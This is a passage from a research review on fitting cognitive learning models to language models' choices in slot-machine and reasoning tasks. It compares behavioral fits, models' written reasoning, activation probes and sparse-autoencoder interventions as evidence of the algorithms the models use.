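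The best programs predicted the choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 better than a recurrent network did, so the network's score was not the highest possible. The researchers think the network had learned accidental features of its training games. It is not known whether the programs reached the highest possible score. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Each round of play was a separate prompt containing the full record, so the researchers could have estimated the highest possible score by submitting some of those prompts many times.

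The programs also reproduced the players' win rates well, but in this test they received the real record before every move. The same advantage let a poor model of DeepSeek score well in Sohail and colleagues' study.

Nearly all of the best programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro learned the values of moves from rewards. The researchers took this as a sign that value learning is important for modeling both. The pattern could also come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote every program and was told to act as an expert in behavioral game theory, psychology and neuroscience. Value learning is a standard idea in those fields, so it would probably have appeared in many programs whatever the players were doing.

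Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended the search to choices by people, monkeys, rats and flies. They first searched for the programs that predicted best, regardless of length, then simplified them while keeping a set share of the improvement over existing models. Across five datasets, the long programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks but were on average about 13 times as complex as the models experts had written. Programs that had to keep only half of the improvement were simpler than the experts' models.

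Even a readable program needs checking, as one result shows. In a four-option game like the one Eckstein and colleagues used, the programs seemed to use prediction errors to update the chosen option's value. When the researchers removed parts of the programs and tested them again, they found that replacing the old value with the latest reward worked equally well. A Rescorla-Wagner model with a learning rate of 1 makes the same replacement, so the code could include a prediction error that was unnecessary.

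In the same programs, the values of the other options drifted toward the recent average reward. This led to the surprising prediction that a high reward on the latest trial should encourage people to repeat their choice, but earlier high rewards should encourage them to switch by raising the values of the alternatives. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found this pattern. They still describe their programs as candidate hypotheses that may not match the brain's mechanisms, and suggest testing them with new experiments and neural recordings.

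Researchers could run the same search on an open language model and have the programs predict the model's exact probabilities after each history, which are a better target than single choices. The histories with the largest errors would then show where a program was wrong.

### Different algorithms at the ceiling

A second copy of an open language model gives every choice exactly the right probability, so it reaches the ceiling in every game. But researchers learn nothing new from it about how the model makes its choices. The two Rescorla-Wagner programs described earlier would both reach the ceiling for a player that ran either one.

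A model with the wrong learning rule can also capture nearly all of the predictable behavior. Suppose a Bayesian learner plays ten-trial games, with a learning rate that falls on every trial. A model with a constant learning rate of 0.20 typically keeps its value estimate within about 0.05 of the learner's. With an inverse temperature of 5, an error of that size lowers the model's log-likelihood by at most about 0.008 nats per choice. If the learner usually picks the machine it prefers with probability 0.73, the largest possible gain over chance is 0.11 nats per choice, and the constant-rate model would capture more than 90% of it.

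Centaur, the version of Llama fine-tuned on people's choices, raises the same empirical question about what accuracy means, on a larger scale. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports results from fine-tuning 14 smaller models on the same data. The paper's reproduction of Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.524 on people it had not seen. Eight of the smaller models, trained with the same settings, scored between 0.509 and 0.537. With different training settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur.

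The researchers suggest that such models can estimate the predictive ceiling, also called the noise ceiling, in experiments like those they trained on. The narrow range of scores supports this, as does a test of what information the models used. Without the task instructions, the models lost only 16% of what they had learned. When what people saw and the feedback they received were hidden, the models predicted worse than chance, so they were not just continuing a pattern of key presses.

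It is disputed whether the scores have reached the ceiling. Each doubling of the training data still improved them, though by less each time, and the researchers accept that their training method might miss patterns in the data. They also cite an argument by Orr and colleagues that finding the limits of predictability requires data from the same people in many tasks. Nobody in this dataset appears in more than one experiment.

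The same models differed much more on 18 experiments unlike those they had trained on, with losses from 0.788 to 1.033. So they can't all have learned the same procedure, even though they were almost tied on familiar experiments. In the terms used earlier, support for a descriptive claim was about equally strong for each model, but support for a functional claim varied widely.

The LAPITHS researchers tried to match Centaur without fine-tuning on human choices. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, information about how the two-step task pays out. For each of 300 human decisions, they asked each model for the next choice 150 times at temperature 0 and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They report that the models fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, whose loss on this task was 0.51, and that some of the differences were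 not statistically significant. A conventional learning model fitted to people's choices had a loss of 0.59.

If the comparison holds, systems with quite different training predict people about equally well, which is why the researchers don't treat Centaur's accuracy as evidence of a humanlike mechanism. But the comparison is rough. It covers only 300 decisions, and a difference that is not significant may still be real. The models also had information about payoffs that players have to discover. The researchers note that their losses are not strictly comparable with Centaur's, which come directly from its token probabilities. Their own estimates depend on how much the answers vary at temperature 0. Every one of the 300 human choices appeared at least once in 150 answers, which is a lot of variation for a setting meant to remove it. A choice that appeared only once would have added 5 nats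 to the total loss, and one that never appeared would have made the loss infinite.

The same researchers make a stronger point about response times. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer on choices where Centaur's probabilities had higher entropy, and treated this as evidence beyond the choices themselves. But people are generally slower when they are less certain, so any model that gets their choice probabilities right will also predict when they are slow, however it arrives at those probabilities. Response times are even less helpful for language models, because the time a model takes to produce a direct answer depends on the hardware and how busy it is, not on how hard the choice was.

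## What language models say about their own strategies

Researchers can treat what a language model writes about its choices as evidence about its algorithm. The value of that evidence depends on when the model writes and what it describes.

Reasoning written before a choice becomes part of the input for that choice. If the model writes "A: 6 wins in 10, B: 1 win in 2", it can use those numbers in generating every later token, so part of the computation can happen in the text. The text might then distinguish procedures that always produce the same choices. For example, one of the two equivalent Rescorla-Wagner programs described earlier would write a running value (0.5, 0.6, 0.48), and the other would list every outcome with its weight. But a model can write out one calculation and base its choice on something else.

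An explanation written after a choice can't have influenced that choice. The network still has access to its earlier internal activity, so the explanation might reflect the real process. But another model that saw only the record and the choice could write something equally plausible. Researchers could test this by replacing the model's choice with the other machine and asking it to explain. If the model justifies the substituted choice as readily as its own, its explanations are poor evidence of how it chooses.

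A language model's general description of its strategy, such as "I try every machine and then stay with the best one", covers many choices. Researchers can turn the description into a rule and compare the rule's predictions with those of a fitted model. If the rule predicts choices in new games, that supports a functional claim. It doesn't show that the language model uses the rule, because the description could be a repetition of standard advice about slot-machine games.

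### Stating the right rule and choosing otherwise

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how often a model follows a rule it has just written down. They told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to play by the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. This rule adds a bonus to each option's average reward, with larger bonuses for options played less often. An untried option has an infinite value, so a UCB player tries every option once before repeating any. On each turn, Gemma had to write out the rule, calculate a value for every option and then choose. It played 64 games of 50 turns each.

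The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. They called a choice greedy if it was the best button already tried but the rule favored another. The paper reports the share of correct calculations as both 87% and 89%, and its breakdown adds up to 90%. In that breakdown, 58% of all turns combined a correct calculation with a greedy choice. So after a correct calculation, Gemma chose greedily 64% of the time and followed the rule 24% of the time.

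Under this definition, every greedy choice is a failure to try a new button, because once a player has tried them all, the best tried button is also the best overall. The gap therefore concerns one part of the rule. The Gemma models did much better when the experimenters made them try every button at the start.

The researchers' sample response shows how the rule broke down. Blue had four plays, green had seven and the other buttons had none. Gemma wrote values of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. The correct values under its own formula were 1.58 and 1.62, though it had the order right. It gave the untried buttons an infinite value, with a note about exploring them later. Then it contradicted itself by writing that green had the highest value, and it chose green, as a reader could have predicted from that statement.

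After choosing, Gemma wrote that the formula favors green because green's average is based on more observations. This is backwards, because the formula gives the bonus to buttons with fewer observations.

These results show that a model can state a rule and calculate with it without following it. Stronger instructions, including hints that untried buttons are always better, made little difference. The experimenters told Gemma to use the UCB rule, so the results don't show that language models misdescribe their own strategies.

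*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap when models were not given a rule to follow. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4, chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, catalyst or reaction. They mentioned exploration 92% of the time in their written reasoning. The researchers then fitted a choice model with separate terms for each candidate's predicted value and the uncertainty of that prediction. According to the fit, the language models favored candidates with little uncertainty more strongly than the standard search methods in the comparison did.

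A second language model read each piece of reasoning and rated how strongly it expressed an intention to explore. For models without statistical tools, these ratings did not correlate with how rare or novel the chosen candidates were. But the second model also estimated from the reasoning which components the model that wrote it expected the best candidate to have. Those estimates correlated 0.76 with the components selected.

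Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but stay too close to the examples in their prompts. They call this a competence gap rather than a gap between intention and action, and they support this with the finding that removing the history from the prompt restored exploration. Sincerity is harder to establish, since a model that mentions exploration because texts about experiments usually do would also produce ratings unrelated to its choices.

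### How written reasoning changes the fit

If a model does part of its computing by writing, a behavioral fit should give different results when the model writes before it chooses. In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 with two prompts each, one asking for a choice alone and the other asking the model to think out loud. They also tested three models trained to reason, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

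One task had two machines with steady average payoffs and lasted 10 rounds. The other had four machines whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. The researchers compared the models with 45 people who had played the first game and 31 who had played the second. In the fitted model they used for both games, each machine's score is:

score = β × (Q + φ × S + ρ × repeat)

Q is a Kalman filter's estimate of the machine's average reward, S is the uncertainty of that estimate, and "repeat" is 1 for the machine chosen last and 0 for the others. β is the inverse temperature of the usual softmax choice rule, so a lower value means more random exploration. A positive φ means the player seeks out uncertain machines, which psychologists call directed exploration. ρ measures the tendency to repeat the last choice.

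In the steady game, the models without reasoning explored at random about as much as people did, but showed less directed exploration and less repetition. Reasoning raised both. The Gemini reasoning model came close to the human values, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded them. In the changing game, all the language models explored more randomly than people. Reasoning raised φ there too, but it stayed negative for every model, which means that, according to the fit, they still avoided uncertain machines. The journal version reaches the same conclusions. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* similarly reports that extended reasoning greatly improves how models combine evidence but only modestly improves how they gather it.

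The negative φ could also reflect a lasting preference for familiar machines. The repetition term covers only the last choice, and the filter is most certain about the machines a player has tried most, so a longer-lasting preference for them would look like avoidance of uncertainty. The fits also assume that every player learns like a Kalman filter. If reasoning changed how a model combines outcomes, the change could appear only as a shift in the other parameters.

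Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, directly measured how models combine evidence. They showed seven open models a sequence of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard condition used 40 letters, and one target appeared about four more times than the other. After the last letter, each model answered twice from the same conversation, once immediately and once after reasoning. The researchers then estimated how strongly the letter at each position influenced the answer.

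To count correctly, a model must weight every letter equally. The direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters, with a small extra weight on the first and little on the middle. On average, they were hardly better than guessing. After written reasoning, the weights were nearly equal and the answers were more accurate.

For the same model and the same history, a recency-weighted value would roughly summarize the direct answers, and a plain count would summarize the reasoned ones well. A learning rate fitted to direct answers can therefore disagree with a written tally even when both are correct. Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiments are consistent with this, since three of their models gave a record of 64 tosses close to its full weight once they had written out the totals.

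Xue and colleagues think the models, by writing out their reasoning, build a count that they lack when they answer directly. In the transcripts they examined, the models went back through the letters and wrote down counts, and the position that produced the answer attended partly to those counts. The reasoning was also longer when there were more letters, as recounting would require. But they chose the transcripts as illustrations, and attention to a number doesn't prove that the number affected the answer. They also couldn't rule out that the network already held a count and that writing only made it easier to use. They proposed altering the written counts to find out, but did not run that experiment.

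### When the written rule and the fit disagree

Suppose a language model plays a slot-machine game and writes on every turn that it is comparing average rewards. But the behavioral model that best fits its choices has a constant learning rate of 0.3, which gives recent outcomes more weight than older ones.

The two accounts make clearly different predictions after some histories. Suppose machine A has given six wins followed by four losses, and machine B one win followed by one loss. The averages are 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B. The constant-rate learner, starting from 0.5, ends with values of 0.23 for A and 0.46 for B. With an inverse temperature of 5, a player that compares averages chooses A with probability 0.62, and the constant-rate learner does so with probability 0.24.

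There are several possible reasons for the conflict, and each has its own test:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model works differently when it answers directly | Fit direct and reasoned choices separately | Only the direct choices favor recent outcomes |
| The usual games hardly distinguish the two rules, and the fit picked the wrong one | Use histories like the one above | The model chooses A about 62% of the time |
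| The model leaves early outcomes out of its tally | Check the tally against the record | The tally is wrong, and the choices follow it |
| The model settles on a choice before it writes | Force an answer before the tally | The early answer matches the final one |
| The model writes a correct tally but chooses from the record | Edit the tally | The choice does not change |
| The model uses both | Change the tally and the record separately | Each change shifts the choice |

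In the edited-tally test, the researchers stop the model right after it writes the two averages. They swap the numbers, so that A has 0.50 and B has 0.60, and make the model choose immediately. If the choice depends only on the written averages, the probability of A falls from 0.62 to 0.38. If it depends only on a recency-weighted value that the network computes from the record, the probability stays at 0.24.

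The test needs a control edit that changes the wording but not the numbers, because any odd text might change the choice. The model also has to answer immediately, because if it can keep writing, it may detect that the tally doesn't match the record and count again. A clear result shows that the tally affects the choice, but not that the model calculated the tally correctly. To check that, researchers have to compare the unedited tallies with the record.

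The closest experiment so far is by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small maze drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. On each turn the model received the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

In one test, the researchers gave the model the maze from one turn and the start of its reasoning from another turn that had ended in a different move. When they forced an answer, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its original move at most 0.17. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if the probability of its original move was below 0.7 at that point, and 62.5% of the time if it was at least 0.95.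 A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

The written text clearly influenced the choices. But the added sentence named a move, so the model may have just followed the suggestion. The borrowed reasoning contained both facts about another situation and hints about what to do, and the test did not separate their effects. Editing a tally would be more informative, because that would change a number without suggesting a move.

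### When the transcript is better evidence than the fit

Researchers have the most reason to trust a transcript when the model works out its choice in the text. The transcript then shows the intermediate quantities, which a behavioral fit does not, and researchers can edit them one at a time. If changing the average written for option A shifts the choice by about as much as the stated rule predicts, that is better evidence that the model averages than any likelihood score.

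A model's written reasoning may not show how it chose, because the model may reach its answer before it finishes writing or without needing the text at all. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced an answer each time. In half of the 1,276 decisions, the preferred move stopped changing before the model was 49% of the way through its reasoning. When the model explicitly stated a decision, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. They cite two other 2026 studies in which models settled on an answer well before they stopped writing. If the preference settled in the first half of a transcript, a reason that appears only in the second half probably didn't determine the choice.

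During the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from a random guess among four moves. Its preferred move then changed six times on average before settling. Most choices in this task were still unsettled when the model began writing, so the early text could have shaped them.

Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned some models on a UCB program's choices alone and others on its choices with the calculations written out. Both versions performed about as well as the program. A model can evidently learn to play this well without writing out the calculations, so even when it writes a correct one, that calculation might not be what produces its choice.

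When a model's stated strategy differs from its choices, a fit to the choices can describe its behavior more accurately than the stated strategy does. When Gemma calculated correctly, the UCB rule it stated predicted 24% of its choices, while a rule that picks the best button already tried would have predicted 64%.

Even a transcript that passes the edited-tally test covers only the steps the model writes down. If the model writes "6 wins in 10", the text doesn't show how the network found the six wins in the record or how it turned the comparison of two averages into a choice, because those steps happen in the network's activations.

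## Decoding values and prediction errors from activations

Researchers who can download a language model can look inside it for the steps that it doesn't write down. Many borrow a method from neuroscience, which Daw and colleagues also used when they searched the ventral striatum for prediction errors:

1. Fit a learning model to the choices.
2. Run the fitted model through the same games to get its hidden variables, such as the value of machine A, on every trial.
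3. Record the network's activations at the same point in each trial, for example at the last token before the choice.
4. Train a linear probe to estimate the variable from the activations in some games, then test it on other games.
5. Do the same for the variables of rival models and compare the results.

Suppose the fitted learning rate is 0.2 and the player plays machine A five times. The fitted model and the Bayesian learner described earlier give these numbers:

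| Trial | Reward | Fitted value before the play | Prediction error | Bayesian estimate before the play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.54 | +0.46 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.67 |

If probes recover the fitted values much better than they recover the Bayesian estimates, that favors the constant learning rate. But the two sets of values are correlated here, so the comparison needs games in which they diverge, such as the reordered ones described earlier.

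### Predicted trajectories in gpt-oss-20b

Guiomar and colleagues, whose game with disabled buttons came up earlier, used a behavioral fit to predict how a language model's activations should change. In the game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased button. Only the final answer earns points, so the researchers could score how well a player gathers evidence separately from how well it uses that evidence.

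Each red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), and each green result divides them by five. With these settings, the best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be biased, then name the most likely one at the end. This strategy succeeds in 68% of games.

Forty-six people played 100 games each and succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best language models. The 28 language models ranged from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight of them played at both low and high reasoning effort. To find out where players lost points, the researchers gave each player's evidence to an ideal decision-maker. People lost 1.5 percentage points by gathering poor evidence and 5.8 by using it poorly. At high effort, the eight models lost an average of 5.1 points by gathering poor evidence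 and 2.9 by using it poorly.

The behavioral model starts from the exact Bayesian probabilities and distorts them with a few fitted parameters:

- **Memory:** A positive value makes old evidence fade, and a negative one gives the earliest evidence the most weight. At 0.22, evidence loses a fifth of its weight each round, just as it does with a learning rate of 0.2. At zero, all evidence counts equally.
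- **Strategy:** One parameter sets how closely the presses follow the evidence, and another does the same for the final answer.
- **Bias:** These parameters capture preferences for particular buttons and a tendency to repeat the last press.

Another parameter measures how well the player avoids unavailable buttons. High reasoning effort usually moved memory closer to zero and made the final answer follow the evidence more closely.

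The fitted model predicted new games better than each player's overall choice frequencies did, for people and for every language model. But those frequencies ignore the evidence in each game, so this result doesn't favor the fitted model over other rules that use that evidence. A sample transcript in the paper suggests one such rule. The language model counted three reds in four presses of A and five in seven of C, and chose A because its share of reds was higher. The Bayesian calculation also favors A in this game, but the two rules can disagree. One red in one press is a higher share than nine in ten, yet the Bayesian odds favor the button with nine in ten by 22 to 1. Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "remain behavioral" and treat them as hypotheses about the mechanism.

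They then examined gpt-oss-20b in 50 games at each effort level. For each round, they averaged the residual stream over the last five tokens of the model's reasoning. Linear probes estimated the model's choice from these averages with an R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. When they trained a probe at one effort level and tested it at the other, R² fell to about zero.

The researchers compared the activations with the fits in one example game, where the evidence favored C until about round 11 and A after that. According to the fits, the model's memory should follow this switch at high effort but stay with C at low effort. The researchers averaged the layer-1 activations for each of the four choices and checked which average was closest to each round's activations. At high effort, the activations moved away from C's average on round 12, passed near B's and stayed near A's from round 14. At low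 effort, they stayed near C's throughout.

The activations moved as the fits predicted, but this result comes from one game, and the probes decoded the choice rather than the fitted memory. A move from C's average to A's may show only that the model had started choosing A. The last few tokens of its reasoning may name the button, and layer 1 is so close to the input that its activations probably still reflect individual words. The probe's failure to transfer between levels of effort is some evidence that it doesn't just detect the letter, although a constant shift in the activations could also reduce R² to zero. Guiomar and colleagues call the evidence correlational and say that they did not try to find the fitted variables. A stronger test would take rounds from all the games, match them on the model's choice, and check whether the activations still track differences in the fitted memory.

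### Value and prediction error in reasoning tasks

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar variables in models as they solved problems, mostly in mathematics. They define value as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer by continuing from its current point. They trained a small two-layer network to predict this from the activations in one layer, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. With less than 1% of the inputs left, the predictions were about as good as before. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", though each is a single number in the residual stream.

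The probe's score is how often it ranks a problem the model will solve above one it will fail. Before the model had written anything, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.62 for question length alone. By the end of the response, it mostly scored above 0.8. The pruning shows that a few of the layer's activations are enough to predict success, but the rest of the layer may contain the same information.

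Setting the top 1% of value neurons in layer 2 to zero cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75% to 37%. Removing the same number of random neurons had no such effect, and accuracy on two tests of factual recall hardly changed. The model evidently needs these neurons for mathematics, but this doesn't show that they represent value, because damaging anything that mathematics depends on would lower the score. Xu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations.

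Their "dopamine neurons" are supposed to encode prediction errors. To calculate these errors, they split each response into paragraphs and had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct answers estimates the value at that point, and the prediction error is the change in value from one paragraph to the next. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, its prediction error is +0.4. They trained and tested their probe only on paragraphs with changes larger than 0.3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the calculated errors averaged 0.28 across layers.

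This prediction error and the one in a slot-machine game are both special cases of the temporal-difference error:

error = reward + value of the next state − value of the current state

The full formula also multiplies the next state's value by a discount factor, which was almost exactly 1 here. A slot-machine trial ends with its reward, so there is no next state and the error is the reward minus the value. In the middle of a mathematics problem there is no reward yet, so the error is the change in value. The two errors take the same form only in the last paragraph of the solution, when the answer turns out to be right or wrong.

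The errors may also have different roles. The Rescorla-Wagner model uses its error to update a value, but Xu and colleagues do not show that the language model does this. They also calculated the errors from repeated attempts instead of fitting them to choices. Their study therefore gives some evidence that models track their progress on a problem, but not that they learn from reward by prediction errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports temporal-difference features in Llama 3 70B from tasks closer to the slot-machine game.

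### When a reward detector looks like a prediction error

In the five-trial example, the prediction error is positive after every win and negative after every loss, so an activation that registers only whether the last play won would track it closely. If a machine pays half the time and the player uses it on every trial, the long-run correlation between the reward and the prediction error is √(1 − α/2), where α is the learning rate. This is 0.95 when α is 0.2. A language model can have such an activation without any learning, because the outcome is written in its prompt.

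The standard control estimates the effects of reward and expected value separately. A true prediction error rises with reward and falls by the same amount with expected value, while a reward detector doesn't depend on expected value. Two brain-imaging studies, *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* and *The value of what's to come*, ran this test and found effects with opposite signs. A signal failed the test in *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, where an area that responded to the reward from the chosen option showed no sign of responding to the value the monkeys had expected from it.

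The errors in the mathematics study need a similar control, because each one includes the current value. If the values before and after a paragraph had equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, an activation that perfectly tracked only the current value would have a correlation of 0.5 with the change, well above the probe's 0.28.

Because rewards dominate prediction errors, the errors also depend only weakly on the learning rate. For the same machine, the errors from learning rates of 0.05 and 0.4 correlate at 0.92, while the values correlate at only 0.58. The same problem appears in brain studies. In *Stimulus-Dependent Adjustment of Reward Prediction Error in the Midbrain*, much the same regions correlated with prediction error for eight learning rates from 0.001 to 0.4. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (Wilson and Niv, 2015) examined this insensitivity mathematically and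 in two published datasets. The insensitivity makes it easier to locate a signal, since a poorly fitted learning rate does little harm. But finding a prediction error in a language model would not confirm that its learning rate is 0.2, so researchers who want to test the rate should decode values instead.

### Signals that drift together

Values change slowly, and any two slowly changing signals can correlate by chance. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose activity drifted at random and compared this activity with action values (the values of individual actions) from an unrelated simulated game. The standard test classified 42% of these neurons as representing an action value, although about 10% were expected by chance. The share was the same among simulated neurons that did represent an action value.

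Real recordings gave similar results. With the same unrelated values, the test picked out 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anesthetized rats. The test treats trials as independent, but when both signals drift, neighboring trials largely repeat the same information. Adding trials makes the results look more certain but doesn't fix this problem.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a control that compares each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron only if its activity matches the values from its own session unusually well. When they applied this control to earlier recordings from rats, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

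Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied with a larger set of recordings in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. They used the same control and three others, including one that compares real neurons with artificial ones that drift in the same way. They still found action-value signals above chance in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum. They also argued that comparing sessions can be too strict. In their experiment, the better option switched sides in every block, so values from different sessions resembled each other, and a neuron that does encode value could also match values from the wrong session well.

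A language model's activations can also drift, since the record in the prompt grows longer with every trial. The value of the machine that a player settles on often rises over the same period, so an activation that reflects only the length of the record could be mistaken for one that reflects value. Researchers can check for this by comparing each game's activations with the values from other games of the same length. A better option, rarely practical with animals, is to run hundreds of independent games and compare the activations at the same trial in each one, say trial 20.

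### Rival variables and the best of thousands

Even a signal that depends on the task may not be a value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that never computes the value of either action. It stores only a preference for one action over the other and updates it from rewards. Of the simulated neurons that encoded the learner's choice probability, 38% were classified as action-value neurons. A neuron counted as one if it correlated significantly with one action's value but not the other's, and a weak correlation can easily miss significance by chance. In the recordings of Shin and colleagues, at most 23% of the action-value neurons in any area responded to action value alone. The rest also tracked the sum of the two values or the difference between them, and the difference is closely related to the choice probability.

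This problem is unavoidable near a language model's output. The last layer has to contain the difference between the two logits, so if the Rescorla-Wagner model fits the choices well, a probe will find its "value difference" there whatever algorithm produced the choices. Researchers can control for this with histories that leave both machines' values at 0.3 or both at 0.7. The fitted choice probability is 0.5 in each case, so a signal for the values should change while a signal for the choice should not. A count of all the wins in the prompt would also change, so the test also needs histories that raise one machine's value and leave the other's alone.

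Searching many activations can also turn up correlations by chance. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, none of them related to value, and a researcher compares each one with the fitted values over 100 independent trials. The best match will typically have a correlation of about 0.37, or about 0.44 if the researcher searches 32 such layers. A probe that combines all 4,096 activations can match 100 training values perfectly, even if those values are random numbers.

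The remedy is to choose the activation, layer and settings on some games and report the result on others. All trials from a game have to stay on the same side of the split, because neighboring trials have almost the same record and value. Xu and colleagues reported their average score of 0.67 at the pruning level that worked best, so it may be slightly too high. Their transfer test is more convincing. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 0.69 on another, although question length alone scored 0.66.

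## Changing internal variables and watching the choices

A probe can recover a value that the network never uses, so researchers have to change the value to find out whether it affects the choices. If the choices change, the value, or something that changed along with it, helps cause them.

Removing a signal tests whether the behavior depends on it, and adding the signal tests whether it is enough to produce the behavior. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes both tests in a study of how training improves a small model's mathematics. As with Xu and colleagues' value neurons, a drop in performance after removal is weak evidence about what the signal represents.

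### Sparse autoencoders

In a large network, a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept often involves many activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate the concepts. Its encoder turns a token's activations into a new, usually longer list of numbers, called features, and sets any negative ones to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training minimizes:

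loss = reconstruction error + β × penalty on feature activity

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one token, so a few active features have to describe it.

The autoencoder's training doesn't specify what its features should mean. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call them only "seemingly interpretable". Researchers often name a feature after a variable it correlates with, so the name is a hypothesis. To switch a feature off, they set it to zero, use the decoder to rebuild the activations without it, and feed the result to the network's later layers.

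### Temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B

In a study first released in October 2024, Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B, an open model from that year. Their main game was a simplified two-step task in which Llama picked left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then picked left or right again for points. The same choices always led to the same result, so there were no rare transitions.

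The points come only after the second choice, so the researchers modeled Llama with Q-learning, a rule that can pass rewards back to earlier choices. It stores a value for each action in each state, so the temporal-difference error described earlier becomes:

error = reward + γ × value of the best next action − value of the action taken

The researchers set the discount factor, γ, to 0.99 and the learning rate to 0.1.

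Suppose going left at the start has a value of 3 and leads to the apple, where the best action has a value of 6. Going left earns no points, but its error is 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94, so its value rises to 3.29. If the best action at the apple then earns 9 points, its error is 3 and its value rises to 6.3. The next time Llama goes left, the increase from 6 to 6.3 will raise the value of going left further.

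A short-sighted learner has a discount factor of zero, which makes it a Rescorla-Wagner model. The first choice never produces a reward itself, so this learner never comes to prefer either option at that step.

Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random actions in the first 7 episodes of each run. It scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did no better than chance. Q-learning fitted the large model's choices better than the short-sighted learner did, with a total loss of 2,729 compared with 2,864 (p = 0.001), but neither predicted the choices very well. If these totals cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, the average losses are 0.59 and 0.62 nats per choice, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip.

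The researchers then trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks, or layers, using the activations at the word "pick" just before each choice. One feature in block 34 correlated most strongly with the Q-learning error, at 0.58. This figure may be slightly too high, because they searched many features for the best match. They also averaged the error over the last four transitions, partly because that window fitted Llama's activations well.

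Next, they switched the feature off before each choice. Llama earned fewer points, and Q-learning predicted its choices less well. As a control, they switched off a different feature in the same block, the one least correlated with the error, and this did not make the choices less like Q-learning's. When they multiplied the original feature by −10, features in later blocks correlated much less with Q-learning's values and errors.

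In a second task, Llama read records of Q-learning agents moving around a 5-by-5 grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better when the record gave the true rewards than when the rewards were random. But removing the rewards made no difference to its accuracy early on and lowered it by only a few percentage points later, so most of its accuracy came from the pattern of moves. Switching off four features that correlated at 0.75 or more with the error clearly worsened the predictions, while switching off control features had very little effect.

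In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read 401 words produced by a random walk on a network of 15 words and had to predict each next word. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate how often a walk will visit each word in future, and one feature in block 64 correlated strongly with the errors of such a learner. Switching it off reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. However, each word has four equally likely successors, so the best possible accuracy is 25%, and a model can reach it just by remembering those successors. The feature therefore helps with a task that doesn't require temporal-difference learning.

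### Rival explanations for the lesion results

The lesions are evidence that the block 34 feature, or something mixed in with it, helps Llama play the two-step task. They are much weaker evidence about what the feature represents.

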